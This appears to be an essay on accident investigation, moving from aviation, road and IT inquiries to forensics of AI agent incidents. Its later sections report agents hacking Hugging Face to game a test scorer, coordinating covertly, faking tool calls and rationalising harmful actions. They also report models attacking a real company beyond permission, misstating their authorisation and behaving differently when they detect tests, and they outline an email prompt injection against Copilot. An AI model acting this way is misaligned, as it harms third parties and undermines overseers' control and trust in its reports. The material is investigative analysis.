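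Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, realised that people could turn the pictures back into sound and posted about it on social media. John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He told Michigan Public that he knew nothing about audio, and that writing the code by hand would have been possible but much slower. McElhone did not publish his version, but other people published theirs.

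On 21 May the NTSB announced that its whole docket system was temporarily unavailable, according to *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices*. The public lost access to the files of thousands of investigations, most of them unrelated to UPS. In its *Docket Status* notice, the NTSB said it needed to examine the extent of the problem and possible solutions. The board restored most of the files within days, including those on Flight 2976, but was still reviewing 41 dockets when Michigan Public reported on the closure.

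Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, called posts using the audio "disgusting" and "manipulated" and urged social media companies to remove them. She said the ban protected privacy and the integrity of investigations, and showed respect for victims and their families. Manley accepted that he should have warned the NTSB privately. He also thought the reconstructed audio made the pilots seem calmer and more professional than the transcript did.

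The NTSB had kept the original recording in a secure room and published a technical picture that experts could examine. The picture contained much of the same information, and AI made it easy for someone without audio training to extract it. Investigators will now have to check whether someone can reconstruct protected material from any chart or measurement they publish. If they publish much less as a result, outsiders will find it harder to check their work. In this case outsiders might have helped, because the NTSB still hadn't identified the ringing sound by the end of its May hearing.

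### What protection can cost

Protecting testimony and records from later use can hide wrongdoing. For example, a maintenance manager might tell air accident investigators that he signed for inspections nobody did. The police may never hear about it, and if the paperwork looks right, they may not discover it themselves. People might also take less care if they think that speaking frankly to investigators will spare them punishment.

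The Thirlwall Inquiry into baby deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised a related concern about the NHS. Doctors repeatedly reported worries about patient safety, but senior leaders delayed decisive action. Mondaq's *Has The NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, a law-firm commentary, says the inquiry's report questioned whether parts of the NHS had become so keen to avoid blame that they were reluctant to hold individuals accountable. This is a warning about how managers can misuse the language of no blame, but it is not evidence against safe space itself, because the managers' failure to act on warnings didn't depend on any ban on disclosing investigators' interviews.

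Other bodies can pursue wrongdoing while a safety inquiry is under way. After a rail crash at Bedford, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch published an interim report in October 2026 while the British Transport Police looked into possible crimes and the rail regulator into possible breaches of its rules (Mondaq, *RAIB Interim Report Identifies Early Factors In Bedford Rail Crash*, 2026). At Shoreham, the police interviewed Hill themselves. But a suspect can refuse to answer police questions, so the police may not learn what the suspect told the safety investigators.

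In principle, police and families can also examine the same physical evidence. This works well for film or maintenance records, which anyone can copy, but less well for a cracked part that investigators have to cut open. The police may be able to send an expert to watch, while a family may not learn about the test until it is over.

Bereaved families and injured passengers can lose the most when they cannot hear a recording. Canadian law lets judges weigh the protection of cockpit recordings against the need for a fair trial. In March 2015 an Air Canada plane had an accident while landing in snow at Halifax, and 25 people went to local hospitals. Passengers sued for negligence. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that the cockpit recording could be disclosed in their case, according to its *Case in Brief* (2022). A court can allow a recording to be used in a lawsuit without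 making it public, by restricting who hears it.

Some supporters of protection would make an exception for gross misconduct. In the debate published on TheyWorkForYou, the Conservative MP Caroline Johnson defended safe space but distinguished mistakes from reckless acts, for which she said people should be accountable. Few would disagree, but the exception makes the promise to witnesses less certain. The maintenance manager may not know whether a court will call his conduct careless or reckless, and his lawyer will probably advise him to say nothing until he does.

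A clearer rule would give very strong protection to what people tell investigators, and let courts release recordings and other evidence that existed before the interviews. The Shoreham ruling came close to this. Families would still lose access to the interviews, but if protection does make witnesses more candid, many of those interviews would have contained much less without it, so families would lose less than it seems. If protection doesn't have that effect, they would lose useful evidence for very little benefit.

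## Inquiries into software and automated vehicles

A software failure rarely leaves a broken part to examine, so investigators have to rely on the system's records, what its makers can reproduce and what the people around it remember. Several official bodies have managed this, mostly with powers that lawmakers designed for crashes or public scandals.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving technology hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake. The NTSB investigated under its usual rules, with Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department as parties, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle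 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber gave investigators data covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Investigators could therefore reconstruct how the software had interpreted the woman in the last seconds of her life:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
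|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
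| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounded |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking by one second, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

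The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But a camera in the car had filmed her putting a phone in the centre console before the drive, her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the tablet had logged no input from her near the time of the crash. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

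The NTSB used streaming records that Tempe police had obtained. At Shoreham, the police wanted evidence from the safety investigators, which raised a worry about candour that did not arise in the Tempe case.

### Rerunning the crash

The NTSB tested in three ways what might have prevented the collision. In the first, a police officer drove the same SUV slowly towards a colleague dressed like the victim and holding a bicycle. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. The victim had been only about 350 feet away when the system first detected her, and nothing had blocked the operator's view. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

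Volvo then simulated what its own braking system would have done if Uber's software had not disabled it. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, and found that the new version would have recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

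Simulations like these are an advantage of investigating software. But both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo modeled its sensors as working perfectly. Uber also had an interest in showing that it had fixed the problem. The results would be more convincing if the board had been able to run the software itself, as Farnborough tested a Comet in its own tank.

### What the NTSB blamed on Uber

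The probable cause statement begins with the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributes these three contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors are the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

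Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly because a new tablet had made it simpler to log the software's mistakes. Managers could check video of the operators but rarely did. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, although she had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

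In a separate statement, the board's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber as well. The company had removed the second person because testing seemed to be going well, much as the operator had presumably stopped watching because the car usually drove itself safely.

The board discusses the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian at length in its findings but leaves it out of the probable cause statement. This is reasonable in that everybody expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so Uber's job was to make sure that a mistake did not kill anyone. But according to Uber's own simulation, better software would have prevented the crash even with the operator looking at her phone. Someone who read only the statement could easily take the crash for an ordinary case of distracted driving.

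Some questions remained open despite the detailed data. The NTSB could not determine how the woman reached the central reservation, or whether she failed to notice the car or assumed it would stop. A short communication delay also made it unclear whether the car started its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. Nobody tested the operator for drugs or alcohol, but a police specialist who examined her at the scene found no grounds for a test.

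Before the report came out, Uber had kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car, and made the software remember an object's movements when its classification changed. The board's recommendations focused on the wider lack of oversight. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies testing on public roads to submit safety reports, which had been voluntary, and to evaluate those reports. It also asked Arizona to have experts review each application before allowing a test.

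### The Texas Tesla crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, Texas, killing Martha Avila, who lived there. The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that can steer, turn and change lanes but requires driver supervision. In July, the NTSB published preliminary findings that supported those of local law enforcement (McClenagan, 2026, *Preliminary NTSB findings*).

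According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. He said he had turned the system on while changing the music and then "passed out". The data can show that the pedal was fully down, but not whether he was conscious.

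That question matters to several proceedings. Avila's family sued the driver and Tesla for negligence five days after the crash, and in July prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. NHTSA had opened its own investigation in June, according to Claims Journal's *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026). A criminal court may have to decide whether the driver is responsible for pressing the pedal. The NTSB need not decide this, and can ask whether a car should accept full acceleration on a residential street from a driver who may have lost consciousness.

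Local authorities first reported that the driver-assistance system was engaged. Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted on social media that the driver had overridden it. The NTSB's findings matched his account. The independent investigation was still useful, because Tesla was about to be sued and the public had good reason to be cautious about the company's account. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to treat the override as a full explanation.

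### The Post Office's accounting system

Failures of the Horizon accounting system led the Post Office to wrongly suspend, dismiss and prosecute sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for more than two decades. Sir Wyn Williams, a former High Court judge, chairs the inquiry into what happened, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). It is a statutory public inquiry, so it can compel people to testify and hand over documents.

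The inquiry heard from 298 witnesses over 226 days of hearings and disclosed 274,604 documents to core participants (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Unlike the inquiry's assessors, the technical expert Charles Cipione gave evidence that lawyers could question. He had studied old fault records from Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, and testified about the system's early problems.

The first volume of the final report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. Williams was satisfied that senior Post Office employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors (quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). An NTSB investigator would be unlikely to write this, because saying that people "should have known" means judging them against a standard.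 The finding is still important here because, although a programming error can produce a false shortfall in a branch's accounts, people decide whether to prosecute someone over it.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full account of how this happened. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), the chair explained that he had been too optimistic in expecting to finish the other five volumes in about a year. These will cover events in chronological order, starting with Horizon's origins. By July 2026 he had sent warning letters to people he planned to criticise in Volumes 2 and 3, and more letters were to follow for the remaining volumes. He decided to publish all five together because readers could not properly understand most of them separately. In November 2026, the inquiry's website still listed only the first volume.

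Detectives are waiting for the Post Office Inquiry's final report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, a journalist's account that questions the reasons for waiting. More often, police investigations delay public inquiries. Keeping liability out of an inquiry saves little time if the people who decide liability wait for it to finish.

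### Data breaches in Finland and the Netherlands

The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to review major cyber incidents. Finland and the Netherlands instead used safety boards that already investigated other kinds of accident.

In spring 2024, an attacker broke into the network of the City of Helsinki's education division and gained access to data on pupils and staff. The Finnish government set up an independent team within the Safety Investigation Authority (Otkes) to investigate. According to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI), this was the first such investigation of a major cyber incident in Finland. The Ministry of Justice said the team would not consider "fault, liability or damages", as it might have said of a train crash investigation.

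The team found a sequence of technical and organisational failures, which MTV Uutiset (2025) summarised:

1. In March and April, the attacker gathered information about the network and tried out passwords. An outdated router crashed, which gave the attacker more information.
2. The city did not notice these preparations, because its monitoring was inadequate.
3. The break-in itself began on 18 April. A week later, the attacker logged in with pupils' usernames and passwords, which had probably leaked in an earlier breach.
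4. A configuration error let pupils' accounts into the system and gave them wide access to the internal network.

The team considered the configuration error decisive. It put the number of victims at about 300,000, while earlier reports had suggested a little over 100,000. It did not identify the attacker, which would be a serious gap in a police investigation, but the city could correct the error and improve its monitoring without knowing who had broken in.

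The investigators gave their report to the government in June 2025, with four recommendations on communication, data management and detecting security weaknesses, according to the City of Helsinki's *Safety Investigation Authority of Finland finishes investigation report on Helsinki data breach* (2025). The city said these were in line with what it was already doing. The city's own data protection was also under criminal investigation, according to its *Authority launches preliminary investigation into data breach*, so officials who had run the network had some reason to be careful about what they told the safety investigators.

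The Dutch Safety Board's 2021 report *Vulnerable through software* examined how attackers had exploited a flaw in Citrix products, which many organisations used for remote work. It also looked at how manufacturers, government and users find flaws and warn each other about them. The board found that warnings did not reach every organisation at risk, partly because the national cyber security centre was mainly responsible for government bodies and vital services. An investigation of a single victim might have established that nobody had warned it without finding out why.

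### Keeping the right records

These investigators traced mistakes back to poor supervision at Uber much as they would have at an airline, without needing a new theory of causes or a new kind of hearing. But they relied on records that someone had chosen to keep, often without a legal requirement to do so.

Uber recorded its test cars in such detail because its engineers used the data to improve the software. The Volvo's standard modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and most of it duplicated Uber's record of the car's movements. From those modules alone, investigators could have established the car's speed but not that the software had mistaken a woman for a vehicle. NHTSA's guidance at the time included data recording among its 12 safety topics, but companies did not have to follow it.

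The software itself also needs preserving. The NTSB recorded which version was on the Tempe car, and by September Uber had a version that behaved differently. A company could replace faulty software across a fleet within days, for good safety reasons, and leave investigators unable to reproduce the failure. A sensible rule would let the company make the repair but require it to keep a working copy of the old version and its settings.

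The same problem exists outside transport. After the Helsinki breach, NCSC-FI advised organisations to keep logs so that they could investigate irregularities later. The organisations with the worst security are probably the least likely to follow this sound advice.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors who would investigate self-driving vehicle incidents to identify and reduce risks, without establishing blame or liability. Ministers must bring most of the Act into force through regulations, and in 2025 they planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

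Researchers have also tried to work out in advance what a robot should record. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and colleagues on a project called RoboTIPS proposed an "ethical black box", which would keep a timed record of a robot's sensor readings, decisions and actions. Their test was to stage accidents with robots and have volunteers play the witnesses and investigators. The organisers know what happened, so they can check whether the recorder captured enough for someone else to find the cause, and add any missing measurement before anyone is hurt in a real accident.

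## Finding causes inside an advanced AI system

An AI agent's transcript is already close to the recorder Winfield's team proposed for robots. But a transcript doesn't show how the model turned its inputs into actions, and the rest of the evidence may be spread across several companies.

### What takes the place of wreckage

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. This table simplifies their nine layers and adds the system's configuration:

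| Evidence | Who usually holds it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in the memory of the chips running the model | Whoever runs the model | Within or between requests |
| The complete text the model received, including documents it looked up | Whoever runs the model or the software around it | With the request, unless someone logs it |
| Transcripts and server logs | The developer, the business using the model, or both | When the holder deletes them, if anyone kept them |
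| Documents that the agent can search | The business using the model | As people add, edit and remove documents |
| Tool records and the agent's saved notes | The business and the tools' suppliers | Depends on the software |
| Configuration, such as the model version, settings and permissions | Split between the developer and the business | At the next update, unless someone keeps the old version |
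| Model weights, the numerical settings that training produced | The developer | Rarely, though the developer can withdraw a model |
| Training data and records | The developer | Rarely |

The evidence that best explains an incident is often in the last two rows, and the business or customer who first notices the harm can't access it.

Airlines have to carry flight recorders, but AI companies mostly decide what records to keep. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that in May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. If an incident comes to light after six weeks, the transcript may already be gone. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events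 automatically once the relevant duties apply. That should help with logs, but it won't give a customer the model's weights.

Agents can also tamper with the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed more convincing ones. Many transcripts were also missing small pieces, and none gave the times of individual actions.

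There was too much material for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data when drawing a chart.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting the model to its tools.
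- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page containing false information.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or doing it.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the harm. "Cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind. Suppose a business asks a coding agent to add payments to its website. If the agent overlooks an existing payment page, that is an error of observation. If it reads about subscriptions but doesn't write code to bill customers repeatedly, that is an error of understanding. Building its own form for card details instead of using a safer ready-made one is a bad decision, and leaving out the code that handles failed payments is an error of execution.

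Investigators need different evidence for each of the three groups of causes. For system factors, they need the system prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documents and a change history. For contextual factors, they need the user's request, whatever the agent read, and details of its tools, including their versions and any errors. The model's written reasoning and actions can help with all three groups. To reconstruct an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and settings.

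The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how a lack of this evidence can leave a cause unresolved. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information, an attack called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor, that the scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, and a contextual factor, that an attacker could put them in the inbox. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two errors might need different repairs, and the model's written reasoning could have helped to tell them apart.

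This checklist is useful, but as with the accident models behind the Swedish manuals, investigators may not look for a cause that isn't on it. Most obviously, it covers a developer's design choices but has no separate category for company problems such as deadlines, budgets or poor supervision, which mattered a lot at Uber.

### Three investigators, one incident

How much an investigator can conclude depends heavily on their access to the system. *White-box* access includes the model's weights and training records. *Grey-box* access covers the logs, instructions, documents and tools around the model, but not its internals. *Black-box* access covers only the system's inputs and outputs.

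Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted document, a prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the checks on transactions. Three parties investigate:

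| Investigator | Access | What it can establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | White-box | The behaviour traces back to tampered examples in the model's later training | High |
| The advice firm | Grey-box | The corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Black-box | The agent behaved harmfully in a systematic way, but the cause could be in the model or in its inputs | Low |

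The regulator also learns that the developer has updated the model since the incident, so it can't be sure that it is testing the system that caused the harm. To avoid this uncertainty, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record linking each behaviour to the model version, settings and documents that produced it. Nobody has yet tested their whole procedure on a range of real investigations.

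"High" confidence seems too generous. Methods for tracing behaviour back to training examples are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, as the two researchers acknowledge. In their example, the developer also reports a fault in its own product. A less honest developer could blame the corrupted document, and the regulator could not independently check the claim.

### Rerunning an episode 100 times

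Investigators can sometimes run the same episode again with an AI agent, which is a great advantage over investigating an aircraft. They can then apply the counterfactual test by experiment.

Here is an invented example. A company uses an AI agent to organise its customer files. The agent opens a supplier's email that says "old records should be cleared", then deletes 2,000 files the company needed. Investigators suspect that sentence. They set up a sealed copy of the system, with the same model version, settings and files, and start it from the moment before the agent opened the email:

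1. They run it 100 times with the original email. The agent deletes the files in 42 runs.
2. They run it another 100 times with the sentence removed and nothing else changed. The agent deletes the files in 3 runs.

The difference is 39 percentage points. Both counts would vary somewhat if the investigators repeated the experiment, so they calculate the standard error of the difference:

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) ≈ 0.052

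A rough 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, is 29 to 49 points. The sentence almost certainly made deletion more likely, at least in the copy.

The sentence was neither sufficient nor necessary for a deletion, since the agent left the files alone in 58 runs with the sentence and deleted them in 3 without it. Investigators mostly want to know whether this particular deletion would have happened anyway. If we assume that the sentence never prevents a deletion, about 3 of the 42 deletions in runs with the sentence would have happened without it. The probability that this deletion would not have happened without the sentence is then 39/42, or about 93%, well above the 66% that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau requires.

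If the agent had deleted nothing in the 100 runs without the sentence, it could still sometimes delete files unprompted. An agent with a true deletion rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of deleting nothing in 100 runs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound is about 3%. At that rate, an agent that does this job 10,000 times a day would make 300 deletions a day. The investigators would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

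After the Washington midair collision, the NTSB could not rerun the flights 100 times with and without the blocked radio call, so it had to rely on inference.

Anthropic has used reruns in a real investigation, after Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the test's fictional target. Researchers restarted the model from the transcript, changed one thing at a time and measured how often it acted against the company's website:

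| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the website |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was real and years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| An explicit instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

In the 23% of runs after the notice, the model almost always just read pages or data. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made little. Someone reading only the original transcript could easily have focused on the wrong question.

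### When reruns mislead

The original incident is a single run and may be unusual. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the break-ins, reported that its most recent model had stopped attacking once it identified a target as real, and listed this among the reasons for cautious optimism. When researchers later reran the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

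The results of reruns also depend on where they start. When researchers reminded another model, Claude Mythos 5, which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A rerun that begins late in an episode keeps everything the model has already done, so even a hundred such reruns provide little evidence of how often the model would have got into that position.

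Investigators sometimes can't recreate the environment in which an incident happened. An agent may have used a live website that has since changed, or attacked a stranger's server that nobody could lawfully attack again. In some of its reruns, Anthropic had another Claude model make up the servers' replies, and acknowledged that the made-up replies might lead to unrepresentative behaviour. The model itself may also be unavailable. METR couldn't run the main model involved in the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it prevents investigators from running the model again, which is the best way to test why it behaved as it did.

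Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. But in every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. These figures are therefore good evidence that the newer models are less reckless in simulations, but much weaker evidence about what any of the models would do if nothing suggested a simulation.

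### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators can give too much weight to a model's written reasoning, which looks like a confession or an alibi. During the real incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. In September Anthropic withdrew its claims about what the models had believed.

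Part of the reason was a set of reruns in which researchers added evidence, at one point in the transcript, that the internet was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with harmful actions about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour more. The belief may still have played some part, because a flat statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the model, in every run, from uploading the software by its original route.

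Questioning the model afterwards is no more reliable. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system. When researchers then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no permission. Leading questions also influence human witnesses, but an investigator can repeat the same interview with a model hundreds of times, which isn't possible with a person, and see how the wording changes the answer. This seems more useful than relying on any single answer.

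Anthropic also used tools that turn a model's internal calculations into plain-language descriptions. The descriptions suggested that Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it didn't write down. The tools can produce false descriptions, though, and the company considered the results inconclusive on their own.

### Technical and organisational causes

An inquiry looks for the technical causes of the model's action and the organisational causes that led people to run the model in a way that let the action do harm.

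Reruns are a good way to find what in a situation triggered an action, but it is much harder to find what in a model's training made it respond that way. Anthropic had every kind of access an investigator could want when it searched for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real, and it found no definitive root cause. OpenAI had similar trouble in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

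The organisational causes of the Claude incidents were easier to establish. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left an internet connection open. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and nobody was monitoring the tests in real time. An investigator could establish these causes from documents, settings and interviews, much as the NTSB did in the Uber case. The counterfactual test is also simple, since Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

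It would be a mistake to stop there, because the model would keep the same tendencies and might meet another open connection. Some organisational decisions also affect the model itself, which makes the two kinds of cause hard to separate. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with practice tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company worried that these tasks might make the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable, so it chose that version, a decision it now calls a mistake.

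It is easy to establish that the company decided to leave out these tasks, but showing that the decision contributed to the incident takes an experiment. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more of the tasks. In simulated tests, this copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. This supports Anthropic's view that leaving out the tasks probably contributed, but it doesn't show that a model trained with them would have behaved properly in the actual incident.

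Normally, only a developer can run such an experiment. According to The Decoder, METR says outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also wants tests that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

### What researchers cannot yet do

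Many of the remaining problems arise before anyone starts looking for a cause. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers haven't agreed on when an AI incident begins and ends. If one faulty model gives the same dangerous advice through 500 different apps, it could count as one incident or 500. Without an agreed way of counting, it is hard to tell whether a type of failure is becoming more common.

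No single organisation can see all the warning signs, because they are spread among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build products on a model. Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. AI also has no widely used system for reporting near misses, which provide some of the most useful evidence in aviation.

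Preserving the context of an incident is especially hard when several agents work together, because the software that stores their notes may not let an investigator trace which agent passed on what. Investigators need technical records, such as logs and changes in permissions, and organisational records, such as who approved a change and what risks they assumed. Keeping more technical records puts users' privacy at risk, because they can contain personal information and attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names.

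Researchers also disagree about how much detail on causes an early incident report should include. The European Commission's draft form has a question about the likely cause and leaves the definitive answer to a later report. Sidhu and colleagues suggest offering prompts about data, the model, its users and the organisation, because an open question may get an uninformative answer. On their form, people can mark certain details, such as dates and the number of users affected, as known, estimated or unknown, and can also select "unknown" as a contributing factor.

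## Who investigated the AI agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to its systems. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked the next day whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

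OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve in the intended way. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

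### Three investigations

Hugging Face published its findings first, on 29 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, outside forensic specialists supported its work. The report includes code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems. The company could trace what the intruders had done there, but OpenAI held the transcripts and the models.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers events from before the attack to the days after it. According to the report, OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service. Forlini noticed that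 OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

METR released a third report, 91 pages long, the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR had worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They provided some of the missing information about the instructions, which had told each agent to use only one specified weakness. The three had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

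### The terms of the outside review

The reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. METR describes its main terms:

- The review would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one.
- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. In practice, nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.
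- The excluded subjects were earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.
- METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

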